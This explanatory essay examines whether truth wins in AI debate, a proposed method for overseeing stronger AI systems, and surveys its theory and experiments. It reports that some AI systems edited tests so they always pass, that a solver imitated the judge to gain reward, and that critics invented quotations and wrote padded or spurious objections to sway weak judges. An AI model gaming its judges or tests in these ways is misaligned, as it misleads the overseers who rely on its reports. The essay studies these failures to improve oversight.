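# Does truth have the advantage in AI debate when a question cannot be easily fact-checked?

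## AI debate and the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie

AI debate is a proposed method for training and supervising AI systems whose answers people cannot check themselves. Two AI systems argue for competing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides which one wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They base their case for it on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

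Researchers have mostly tested the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie on questions with known answers. People also want help with ambiguous questions, long arguments, disputed facts and matters of value. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies debate as a training method in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). It leaves "fuzzy" tasks, which no automatic test can score, to future work, although its authors expect oversight to be most valuable on those tasks.

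### Rewarding answers that nobody can check

Developers need something like debate because of how they train current models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, developers fit a second model to predict those judgments, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second rates highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that when raters cannot, RLHF trains models to sound truthful whether or not they are. Automatic checks can fail in a similar way. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the example of software-engineering systems that edit the test cases to always pass instead of solving the actual problem. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of how a limited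 overseer can evaluate a system more capable than itself.

Irving and colleagues introduce debate by sorting tasks by how hard they are for people to demonstrate or judge. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a picture, and can judge others that they cannot demonstrate, such as a simulated robot's backflip. Some answers are harder to judge because their flaws are too subtle for a person to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaws, but the person may be unable to tell whether they are real, and the objection may have flaws of its own. Debate lets the two systems continue this exchange until they reach a point that the person can judge.

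### The debate game

In its simplest form the game has five steps:

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, following an instruction such as to favour the debater who said the most useful true thing.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss (the game is "zero-sum"), so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

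Developers would run this game many times with copies of the same model on both sides and use the verdicts as the training reward. This is self-play, the technique used to train the Go program AlphaZero. Human judges are slow and expensive, so a model that predicts their verdicts could judge most of the debates. After training, the system can skip the debate and give the answer it would have opened with.

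Unlike in a school debating contest, nobody assigns the sides, so both debaters can argue for the truth if they expect it to win. A debater also only has to refute one of its opponent's points, whereas competitive debaters lose marks for every point they leave unanswered. Irving and colleagues need this second rule to keep debates short. The complete case for an answer is a huge tree of arguments, objections and replies, and a debate follows a single path through it. If both debaters choose their strongest moves, the path they take is evidence about the rest of the tree. The rule works less well when a conclusion rests on many weak pieces of evidence together. For those cases, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack only overconfidence.

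Irving and colleagues supported the proposal with an analogy to complexity theory and a small experiment on handwritten digits. Neither involved human judges or debate in ordinary language.

### What the central claim asserts

Irving and colleagues' central claim is that in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether this is true in any particular setting is an empirical question. If it is, they also hope that both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium of the game, and that training can find something close to such an equilibrium.

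A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only its own. Self-play tends to push towards an equilibrium because when one copy of the model finds a winning trick, the other is rewarded for learning to counter it. *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's plain-language account of the proposal, acknowledges that no theory guarantees that training will reach one. Even if it does, the debaters' behaviour will depend on what wins verdicts, so truth will affect their reward only to the extent that it affects the judge's decision.

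The related notion of incentive compatibility comes from mechanism design, which *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) describes as game theory run in reverse. The designer starts with a desired outcome and looks for rules that lead self-interested players to produce it. A standard example is the sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidding less than the item is worth to you never lowers the price you pay and may lose you the item, while bidding more only adds wins in which you overpay. A selfish bidder therefore does best by bidding honestly. Similarly, a debate is incentive-compatible if a debater that only wants to win does best by arguing honestly for the best answer. Kovařík and Carey (2019) give a formal version in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* They score each answer by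 its distance from the truth, with zero for a correct one, and call a debate truth-promoting when every equilibrium ends at distance zero. But an auctioneer only has to compare numbers, while a debate judge has to form an opinion that the debaters are trying to influence.

The claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie can therefore mean three things. It may mean that a given lie is harder to defend than to refute. It may mean that the debater with the true answer wins more often, other things equal, which is a truth advantage. Or it may mean that the debate is incentive-compatible, which anyone who trains on the verdicts needs. Michael and colleagues explain "harder to lie than to refute a lie" as meaning that the most successful strategies lead judges to good decisions, so they extend the claim from single lies to whole strategies. Irving and colleagues limit the claim to single lies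 and hope that the result for whole strategies follows from it.

An example in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) shows how much these readings can differ. A politician wants to know whether minimum wage increases have gone together with higher or lower productivity. In 32 of the 40 past increases, productivity moved one way, and in the other 8 it moved the opposite way, but she does not know which direction is the majority and has no time to go through them all. She asks two economists, one for each side, to submit four cases each. She checks all eight, so she would catch any lie, and an economist who submits a false case loses immediately. But both sides have at least four genuine cases, so both pass the check, and she still does not know which side has the 32.

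The judge still has to decide. If she falls back on her first hunch, and her hunches are right on 60 per cent of such questions, the economist with the true answer wins 60 per cent of the time, which looks like a truth advantage. But if the economists can choose their own sides and care only about winning, their best strategy is to argue for whatever she already suspects, since that beats any opponent on the other side. She then rewards the wrong answer on 40 per cent of the questions, even though every statement she hears is true and any lie would have failed.

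Heckett and Conitzer propose changing the rule for picking the winner. The politician could announce beforehand that cases from countries with seven-letter names will impress her more. This criterion is irrelevant to wages, but the economist with 32 cases is more likely to meet it. In a stricter version, she publishes a random ranking of all possible sets of four cases, and the higher-ranked submission wins. An economist with 32 cases can form 35,960 such sets and an economist with 8 can form 70, so the wrong side would win only about once in 500 debates. A more natural remedy is to let the economists argue about the total. Irving and colleagues describe such a procedure for counting prime numbers. One debater states the count, the other says which half of the range was miscounted, and they keep halving the range until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check.

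Kovařík and Carey reach a similar conclusion from a model in which debaters cannot lie and can only reveal true facts. Imagine that a bridge is safe only if it passed all ten of its inspections, which it did, and that each debater may reveal three facts. To a judge who thinks each inspection is as likely to fail as to pass, three passes raise the probability that the bridge is safe from 1 in 1,024 to only 1 in 128, so the debater who answers "unsafe" wins by revealing unrelated facts. This judge is naive because she ignores that the debaters choose what to reveal. A more careful judge would ask that debater to name a failed inspection and take a failure to do so as evidence that the bridge is safe. Kovařík and Carey regard such commitments, which an opponent can later show to be false, as critical to the success of debate.

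Good rules can let the honest debater win in both examples, but only because each question depends on items that the judge can look up one by one.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, object that most experiments count a debater as lying whenever it defends the wrong answer, although lying also requires the debater to disbelieve that answer. A debater that believes a false answer may argue for it as well as its opponent argues for the true one. A debater can also mislead while defending the correct answer with accurate statements. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that a debater which needs only to win can still choose, to some extent, which correct claims to present, how to frame them and in what order, and can use these choices to convey information on matters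 outside the question.

### The holiday example

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a traveller who asks "Where should I go on vacation?" and judges the debate. Alice, the first debater, answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and he would win if the debate stopped there. Alice replies that the traveller can't go to Bali because their passport won't arrive in time. Bob counters that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply that could change the traveller's mind, Bob wins. She can't switch to Hawaii, because giving up Alaska concedes that Bali was a good enough counter to it.

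Neither debater lists the beaches, the prices or the average temperatures. If Alice is a strong debater and her objection about the passport was her best one, its failure is evidence that her other objections would have failed too.

Where to travel is a question of preference, but the debaters argue about whether a document can arrive by a certain date, which the traveller can look up. That fact can decide the debate only because the traveller has already done the harder part, choosing between a warm island and a cold wilderness. Irving and colleagues assume a judge who can rank pairs of destinations, so the traveller makes this choice silently as soon as both answers are given. The rest of the debate is about whether the preferred trip is possible.

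Suppose instead that the passport is valid, both trips cost the same and nothing else stands in the way. A traveller with a firm preference would end the debate after two statements, having gained a suggestion but no argument. A traveller without one would need to hear more, but it is less clear what the debaters could usefully say. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gives a second version of the exchange that is closer to this case. Alice objects that Bali is far too hot, Bob says that the traveller prefers too hot to too cold, Alice says that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and Bob points out that it is January. This debate also ends with a plain fact, but in July the debaters would have to keep arguing about what the traveller prefers. Only the traveller can check a claim like that, and people are not always right about what they will enjoy.

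Irving and colleagues consider the possibility that the two places are too dissimilar to compare. Alice could then argue that nobody can answer the question with confidence, and Bob could beat her only by finding an advantage of Bali that, for the traveller, no advantage of Alaska offsets. This works only if the judge rewards justified admissions of ignorance. If the judge rewards them too readily, debaters will plead ignorance about everything and debate becomes useless. Irving and colleagues note that this failure would be easy to see, while the opposite failure, in which debaters give confident answers when they should have admitted ignorance, might go unnoticed.

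The holiday question could still be said to have a true answer. Kovařík and Carey treat the choice of a restaurant this way, measuring an answer's distance from the truth by how dissatisfied the diner would be there. On that definition, a debater who oversells Bali is saying something false, but the opponent has little to refute it with because the traveller cannot find this out until after the trip. Irving and colleagues similarly point out that two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads if the judge never gets to see it.

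### Consultancy, the usual comparison

To test whether an opponent helps the judge, most researchers compare debate with consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. In consultancy, the judge sees the same two answers but questions a single adviser, the consultant. The experimenters randomly assign the consultant one answer to argue for, so the consultant is right half the time. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, with people in all the roles, judges picked the correct answer in 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of consultancies.

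Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which a single expert faces no opponent and is deliberately dishonest in half the sessions. A judge who believed every consultant would score 50 per cent. An ordinary AI assistant may be right much more often than that, so a win for debate over consultancy does not show that debate beats asking a good model. Consultancy can also get worse as models improve. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. The gap between debate and consultancy may therefore widen even if debate does not improve.

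Unlike consultancy, debate also gives the judge a case for each answer and the debaters' replies to each other. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, separate the two with double consultancy, in which the judge reads speeches from one consultant per answer side by side, with no rebuttals. Any gain from debate over double consultancy must then come from refutation, which makes this the closest comparison for a claim about refuting lies. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) argues that experimenters also have to record what judges believe beforehand, since otherwise a correct verdict may only reflect what the judge already knew.

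All of these comparisons measure how often judges reach the right answer with the particular debaters who took part. Irving and Askell warn that honest debaters might win such an experiment only because the liars lacked practice. They want to know whether the winning strategy for a given task and judge is honest, and experimenters who train debaters and keep the best still cannot be sure that no better lie exists. Measuring accuracy also requires an answer that the experimenters treat as correct, but debate is meant for questions where nobody has one. Irving and Askell therefore propose starting with simple, verifiable questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge does not.

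## Questions that a quotation or a single step can settle

A tenant and a landlord disagree about whether a lease allows dogs, and they argue it out in front of a friend who has not read the lease. If clause 14 states that the tenant may keep one dog, the tenant can point to the clause, the friend can read it, and the argument is over. Four things make this question easy to check:

1. A decisive statement exists, meaning a short statement that settles the question once the judge has checked it.
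2. The honest debater can find it.
3. The judge can verify it.
4. The judge can see that it settles the question.

Each of these can fail. The lease may not mention dogs, so the answer depends on several vague clauses and on what the landlord has allowed before. The clause may be in an appendix that the tenant never opens. The landlord may have the only copy. Or the friend may read clause 14 and still not know whether a later clause on nuisance overrides it. In any of these cases, the lease may still allow the dog, but the tenant has no easy way to show it.

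In *Demonstrability and Social Combination Processes on Mathematical Intellective Tasks* (1986), the psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis studied a similar property of tasks that groups solve together. They called a task "demonstrable" if a member with the right answer could convince the rest, and they gave four conditions for this. The group must share a system of words or mathematics in which to state the answer. It must have enough information. Members who are wrong must be able to recognise the right answer when somebody proposes it. The member who is right must have the ability, motivation and time to explain it. Mathematics problems come close to meeting all four conditions, and one correct member was generally enough for the group to get them right. Laughlin and Ellis put matters of judgement, such as ethical or aesthetic questions, at the other end of the scale, because no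 shared system proves one answer correct. Groups tend to follow the majority on these questions.

Nobody in such a group gains by keeping the others wrong, but the opponent in a debate is rewarded for hiding the decisive statement, disputing it or drawing attention away from it. We can therefore use demonstrability to judge when truth tends to win among people who want the right answer, but we need debate experiments to find out whether it still wins against an opponent who doesn't.

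### The digit experiment

Irving and colleagues ran the first such experiment in 2018, using no language, only images of handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection. The judge was a small image classifier they had trained to recognise a digit from only six of its inked pixels. When they picked the six pixels at random, it named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time.

Two programs saw the whole image, and one argued for the true digit while the other argued for a false one. They announced their digits, then took turns revealing one pixel at a time to the judge. After six pixels, the judge chose the more likely of the two digits. The programs picked their pixels by searching through thousands of possible continuations of the debate and testing each against the judge. Irving and colleagues counted an image as a win for honesty only if the honest program beat all nine false digits,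 which it did for 88.9 per cent of the images. When the judge saw only four pixels, debate raised accuracy from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent.

Much of this gain depended on requiring the liar to name its digit in advance. When the liar could win by leading the judge to any wrong digit, and so could change its story during the game, the honest player won only 74.4 per cent of the time with six pixels and 59.7 per cent with four.

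A program could choose pixels that gave a misleading impression, but it could not invent pixels, so the judge could trust each one it saw. The lies that succeeded mostly passed off another digit as an 8 or a 9, for example a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues think this happened because the programs could reveal only inked pixels. The best proof that a digit is not an 8 is a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, and the rules did not let the honest program show one.

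Irving and colleagues also built a version for people, in which the debaters argue in words about whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. Each may reveal only one pixel. Suppose Alice truthfully says that a spot is the cat's green eye, and Bob replies that it is a blade of grass. Alice points out that grass would continue above and below the spot. They continue until they disagree about the colour of one pixel, which Alice can then reveal. She often does not need to, because Bob could reveal it himself if her claim were false, and his failure to do so counts against him. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie, although they played the game only informally. Almost everything the debaters say is unverified, but each claim about the picture can be narrowed to pixels that one of them can reveal. Irving and colleagues doubted that success with cats and dogs would be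 much evidence of how debate handles complex moral questions.

### Stories that the judge can search

Most debate experiments in ordinary language have used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. In these experiments, the judge chooses between the correct answer and a tempting wrong one.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for one answer each. The writers had up to 500 characters and supported their answer with one to three short extracts from the story. They earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The 194 judges were online workers who had 90 seconds with the full story. Some saw only the story, some also saw both sides' extracts, and some saw the story, extracts and arguments. Judges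 did best with the extracts but no arguments, and worst with the story alone. A quarter of the workers who answered a follow-up survey said they mistrusted the arguments.

Neither writer had seen the other's case, so neither had rebutted it. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments, with new extracts, in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. One question asked about the main concern of an alien ship that has captured some people. The right answer was to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer argued that bounty hunters typically want captives unharmed. The opposing writer replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and quoted the ship: "My masters merely wish to question and examine you." That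 quotation comes close to settling the question, and it appeared only because the writer had a false argument to answer.

Such replies did not help on average. Parrish and colleagues selected 16 judges for their accuracy in a trial round and gave them up to five minutes for each judgment. The judges were right 74.8 per cent of the time with extracts alone, 72.8 per cent after reading the arguments and 72.2 per cent after the counter-arguments. These differences were not statistically significant. The arguments also made no difference when the scoring gave judges a greater reward for abstaining when unsure.

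Judges in both experiments could open the story, and in the first they could click on an extract to see it in the text. They could find and verify evidence without relying on either debater, so the arguments could help only by explaining what the evidence meant. We can therefore learn little from these results about cases in which the judge depends on the debaters for the evidence itself.

### Stories that the judge cannot see

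Michael and colleagues created that dependence in 2023 by hiding the story from the judge. The debaters, mostly members of New York University's debate team, could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The software marked each quotation as genuine, so debaters could not misquote the story, though they could still misinterpret it. Michael and colleagues chose questions that every earlier reader with unlimited time had answered the same way. To avoid questions that a single quotation would settle, they also used only those that earlier readers had marked as needing more than one or two sentences of context, so debaters had to collect evidence from several places in the story.

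Judges did better in these debates than in consultancy, even though they saw less of the text. The average debate revealed 3.5 per cent of the story, or about 970 characters, while the average consultancy revealed 5.8 per cent. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges can believe a claim without a quotation if an informed opponent fails to refute it, whereas a lone consultant has to prove everything. This result is the best evidence from the reading experiments that the opponent matters as well as the quotations. But an opponent's failure to refute a claim was evidence for it only because the opponent had read the story and could have quoted it.

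Michael and colleagues recorded every cause that applied to each wrong verdict. In 46 per cent of the debates with wrong verdicts, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence. In 38 per cent, the judge had overlooked a clear argument from the honest side. In consultancy, the most common problem was that the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, which occurred in 52 per cent of the mistakes.

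Finding the evidence was also the main weakness of the AI debaters of the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges were right in 78 per cent of debates and 80 per cent of consultancies, with no detectable difference between the two. GPT-4 quoted about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters did, and 35 per cent of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations.

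Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters. They had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and then pick the most persuasive one. A tool marked a quotation as verified only if it matched the story exactly, and they told the judges to trust only verified quotations. Debates ran for three rounds. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

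| What the judge had | AI judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48 | 60 |
| Consultancy | 54 | 78 |
| Debate | 76 | 88 |
| The full story | 92.5 | at least 89 (estimate) |

Khan and colleagues also tested how much the quotations contributed by having an AI judge debates that contained only quotations, only arguments, or both. The judge was least accurate with arguments alone, because debaters with the wrong answer could lie more easily. It was most accurate with quotations alone, so adding arguments helped the wrong side on balance. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments because people find such debates more natural to read.

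They conclude from this that if debaters could not offer verified evidence, the one with the wrong answer could make up another story in which that answer is right, and a judge who has not read the original could not tell. They expect useful forms of debate to rest on something the judge can verify, such as trusted sources or experimental data.

This limit also applies to Khan and colleagues' best-known finding, which is often taken as a sign that debate will improve as models do. In a tournament between 20 versions of AI debaters, all were more persuasive when they had the correct answer, and this truth advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters. The stronger debaters also used more verified quotations, and Khan and colleagues think this is probably one reason GPT-4-Turbo did well. Part of the larger truth advantage may therefore come from being better at finding the right passage,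 which helps only when the text contains one.

The quotations may also explain why replies contributed so little in experiments with AI debaters. In Khan and colleagues' study, AI judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* compares debate with double consultancy, in which the judge hears a case for both answers but no rebuttals. On easy questions, judges were right 82.5 per cent of the time with debate and 82.2 per cent with double consultancy. On hard questions, the figures were 65.7 and 62.0 per cent. One-turn debates produced the same accuracy as two-turn debates. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, the chance to refute should matter more than this. On these questions, most of the benefit came from hearing a case for both answers.

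### When the judge already has all the information

When the judge cannot see a story, debaters can help by showing the judge parts of it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether debate also helps when the judge lacks skill rather than information. They used nine sets of questions with two answers each. In three sets, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, along with a tool for verifying quotations. In five others, which covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and common misconceptions, the judge saw everything the debaters did. The last set combined text with images. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and four models of different strength acted as judges.

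Debate beat consultancy on all types of question. On questions about an article hidden from the judge, debate also beat letting the judge answer alone, except with the weakest judge. But every judge did better when it could read the article than when it relied on the debaters.

Without a hidden article, debate's benefit over the judge answering alone mostly disappeared. GPT-3.5 did slightly better with debate, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was as strong as the debaters, both did worse with debate. Kenton and colleagues consider the GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro results the most informative, because those judges were weaker than the debaters but strong enough to follow them. They conclude that debate had a small benefit or none.

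Debaters with the correct answer still had an advantage on these questions, often a clearer one than on the questions with a hidden article. A judge who can already work out most of the answers will tend to side with the correct debater whatever either debater says. Debate helps only if the judge does better with it than alone, so a truth advantage in win rates does not show that the debate helped.

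All of these models are now old, and none had been trained to debate or judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate with newer models on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. One model proposed a solution and argued for it. The same model, in a separate role as critic, decided whether to agree, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only the proposer. No model had to defend an answer it thought was wrong, which makes this a fairer comparison than ordinary consultancy.

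The questions were well suited to checking. A critic who thinks a program is faulty can name an input that makes it fail, and the judge can trace what the program does with that input. A critic of a puzzle solution can point to an example grid that does not fit the proposed rule.

Even so, debate helped with only three of the five combinations of debater and judge. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge who approves everything scores badly. Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points in the three successful combinations, mainly because judges stopped approving wrong solutions, and made no difference in the other two.

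Two conditions separated the successful combinations from the unsuccessful ones. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, which amounts to being able to find the decisive statement. The judge also had to check what the critic said rather than weigh it as testimony. In the three successful combinations, judges who reached the right verdict had nearly always done some checking. In one of the unsuccessful ones, with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, the share who checked fell from 67–82 per cent without a critic to 16–31 per cent with one.

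Elasky and colleagues stress that five combinations are few, and both conditions failed in the same two, so the results cannot show whether either condition would be enough alone. A single critique did as well as a full debate. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals, judges reached the same verdict in 94 to 99 per cent of cases on the successful combinations. If a critic can name an input that breaks a program, the proposer has little to say in reply.

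### Training on the verdicts in mathematics

Few of these experiments trained debaters on the judge's verdicts, although debate is meant to be a training method. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* does so with competition-style mathematics problems. A single model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class wrote a solution as the solver, then argued as the critic that the solution was wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes that said the answer was correct, and the critic received the rest. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

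Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7 per cent with debate and 72.6 per cent with the same kind of training but no critic. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so the critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap. After the peak, accuracy stayed close to its highest level only when there was a critic. Without one, the solver learned to win approval in other ways, such as inserting comments that imitated the judge, and its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. The stable accuracy matters because developers who have no correct answers to compare with cannot tell when to stop training.

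A judge can verify many claims in mathematics, since anyone can find a wrong step by recalculating it. But finding one may not settle the question, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a solver can reach the right number by a faulty route. A judge who accepts the criticism may still have to solve the problem. The researchers point out that this loses some of debate's theoretical advantage, which is that the judge only has to check one small step.

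They also tested how hard it is to convince a judge of the truth. Using the correct answers as the training signal, they trained one critic to classify solutions as right or wrong and another to convince the judge of the correct verdict. The first critic learned to classify solutions accurately, but the second improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was hard to sway or its votes were noisy. Even in mathematics, then, a model can recognize a wrong solution and still struggle to demonstrate that it is wrong.

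In another test, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic then learned to invent quotations from the solution and to claim falsely that the solver had misread the problem. The judge could have checked these claims against the problem and solution it had been given, but it was easily swayed. In the reading experiments, software had checked the quotations and marked the false ones. When the solver could reply to the critic, the weakened judge's accuracy rose nearly to the level that the normal judge had reached with a single critique. Rebuttals therefore helped here, though they had not in Elasky and colleagues' experiment, where nobody had trained the critics to win.

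Even the normal judge favoured longer texts. In early runs without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every problem, which must have included many that the solver had got right. The researchers then penalised critiques over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, which kept the game balanced. They think that without some such restriction, debate training will by default produce critics that exploit the judge.

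*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that Wells and colleagues (2026) had less success in a similar experiment. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections, and this got worse over time. The paper attributes the difference to an easier set of problems, which the model could mostly solve from the start, so Wells and colleagues had to handicap it by shortening its reasoning. This explanation remains a guess because the two experiments differ in several other ways, including the models. In both experiments, critics learned to win with bad objections even though a judge could, in principle, have checked every one.

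The researchers acknowledge that the word limit also has a drawback. A critic can say in 150 words that a solver divided by zero in the fourth line, but may need more to explain a subtle error. The limit would be harder to accept when an answer is right only with several qualifications or rests on weighing many pieces of evidence. The limit would not help with an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument containing an error that neither debater can locate, because the critic could not name a particular step.

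## Formal conditions under which the true answer wins

If a critic can point to the faulty line in a program, the judge has little left to check. The mathematical case for debate is that two debaters can reduce even an enormous dispute to one such line. Irving and colleagues proved a result of this kind in their 2018 proposal, and later theorists have replaced some of its assumptions with more realistic ones. In all of these results, the true answer wins only if the question, the judge and the debaters meet certain conditions.

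### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Complexity theory sorts questions by how much time or memory a computer needs to answer them as they get longer. Three classes matter here:

- **P** contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Putting a list of names in order is an example.
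- **NP** contains the questions for which a "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. It may be very hard to seat 200 wedding guests so that no two enemies share a table, but anyone can check a finished seating plan.
- **PSPACE** contains the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go that has a limit on the number of turns.

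Irving and colleagues represent the judge as a polynomial-time procedure H, which reads a question and a debate and outputs yes or no. On its own, H can answer only questions in P. If one debater supplies a proof for it to check, H can answer questions in NP. With an opponent, the game goes further. Alice wants a yes and Bob wants a no, so Alice wins if she can make a statement x₀ to which Bob has no successful reply x₁. Each further turn extends the pattern:

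∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

This means "there is a statement by Alice such that, for every reply by Bob, there is a further statement by Alice", and so on, until H says yes to question q. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play gives the right answer to any question in PSPACE.

To see how a weak judge can settle such a hard question, suppose Alice claims to know the state of a simulated weather system after 1,048,576 steps. The judge can check one step but not a million. Both debaters accept the starting state, and Alice states the final state and the halfway state. If her final state is wrong, either her halfway state is already wrong or an error occurs after it. Bob picks the half with the error, Alice states its midpoint, and they keep halving, as in the prime-counting procedure. After 20 rounds they reach a single step that starts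 from a correct state and ends in a wrong one. The judge checks that step and Alice loses. If Alice told the truth throughout, the last step is correct whichever halves Bob picks.

Alice cannot lie about the result without also lying about some step on the way to it, and each midpoint she states leaves her less room. Bob only has to follow the error. In this setting, it really is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The argument depends on three premises:

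1. The claim breaks into parts, and if the whole is false, at least one part is false.
2. The judge decides the final step correctly.
3. Both debaters play optimally, so Bob always knows which half contains the error. Irving and colleagues give the debaters unlimited computing power to guarantee this.

The theorem shows only that for every problem in PSPACE, there is some polynomial-time judge with which optimal play leads to the right answer. A particular judge, such as a human, may not be good enough. Irving and colleagues suggest that above some threshold of judging ability, debate is limited only by the debaters' abilities. They do not know whether people are above that threshold, and they describe their complexity results as "analogies only".

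Irving and colleagues also found that this way of checking a simulation fails when the steps involve chance. Alice could then choose the random outcomes so that each step is plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely, like a gambler who reports a hundred wins in a row, and Bob would have no false step to point to. They left open how a debate could naturally handle such cases.

### Human judgement as an oracle

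In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) allow for randomness and drop the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. They require the honest debater to be able to win using little more computation than it would take to solve the problem, and the judge to do far less work than that. The honest debater must also have the better chance of winning against every opponent, including one with unlimited computing power. They present this requirement as a formal version of the idea that telling the truth should be easier than lying.

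Their other change is to represent human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers yes or no to any question. The debaters consult it by predicting what people would say, while the judge asks actual people, which is the expensive part.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with contracts. A misplaced comma can cost millions, so every passage has to be right, but experts cannot read every contract that a model drafts in training. In the simplest protocol, a debater called Alice writes out all her reasoning, her opponent Bob points to one step that he thinks is wrong, and people judge only that step. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the contract is. The protocol needs two opposed debaters because the classic theorems showing that a weak judge can check a single powerful adviser fail when the task involves a black box.

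People often disagree, so in the more realistic version the oracle answers yes with some probability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice follows a plan to collect the studies, discard those with clear methodological flaws and analyse the rest. Suppose she discards a study and estimates that three-quarters of people would call it clearly flawed. If Bob challenges this estimate, human raters judge the study. Alice wins if the share who call it clearly flawed is close enough to three-quarters, and otherwise Bob wins. Alice and Bob jointly draw the random numbers that turn each estimate into a yes or a no, so Alice cannot pick convenient outcomes.

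The raters' vote therefore determines whether Alice predicted the vote correctly, not whether the study is flawed. If three-quarters of them see a flaw that isn't there, Alice's estimate is still correct. The oracle in this model cannot be mistaken, because its answers help define the right result. The right answer about caffeine is whatever people would probably conclude if they carried out the whole plan themselves. When the judgement is disputed, the correct answer can change with the choice of raters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement is fallible, and they leave open whether their theorems extend to an oracle that is wrong on some questions.

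The guarantee also depends on a number K, which measures how sensitive the conclusion is to small changes in these probabilities. If the probability of a yes changes by at most some amount on every judgement, the probability that the whole procedure ends in yes changes by less than K times that amount. The number of human judgements needed grows with K², so debate saves work only if K grows more slowly than the square root of the number of steps.

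This matters for questions that require weighing considerations against each other. For example, a plan might ask for T separate yes-or-no judgements and follow the majority. If people say yes to each with probability 0.7, overturning the result would take a shift of about 0.2 in every probability, so K stays at about 5 or less however large T is. If opinion on each judgement is almost evenly split, K grows in proportion to √T, and the theorem guarantees no saving over asking people about everything. The constants are also so large that, even when K is 1, the protocol as written requires millions of human judgements of the disputed step. The theorem is therefore useful for showing how the required work grows, rather than as a procedure to run.

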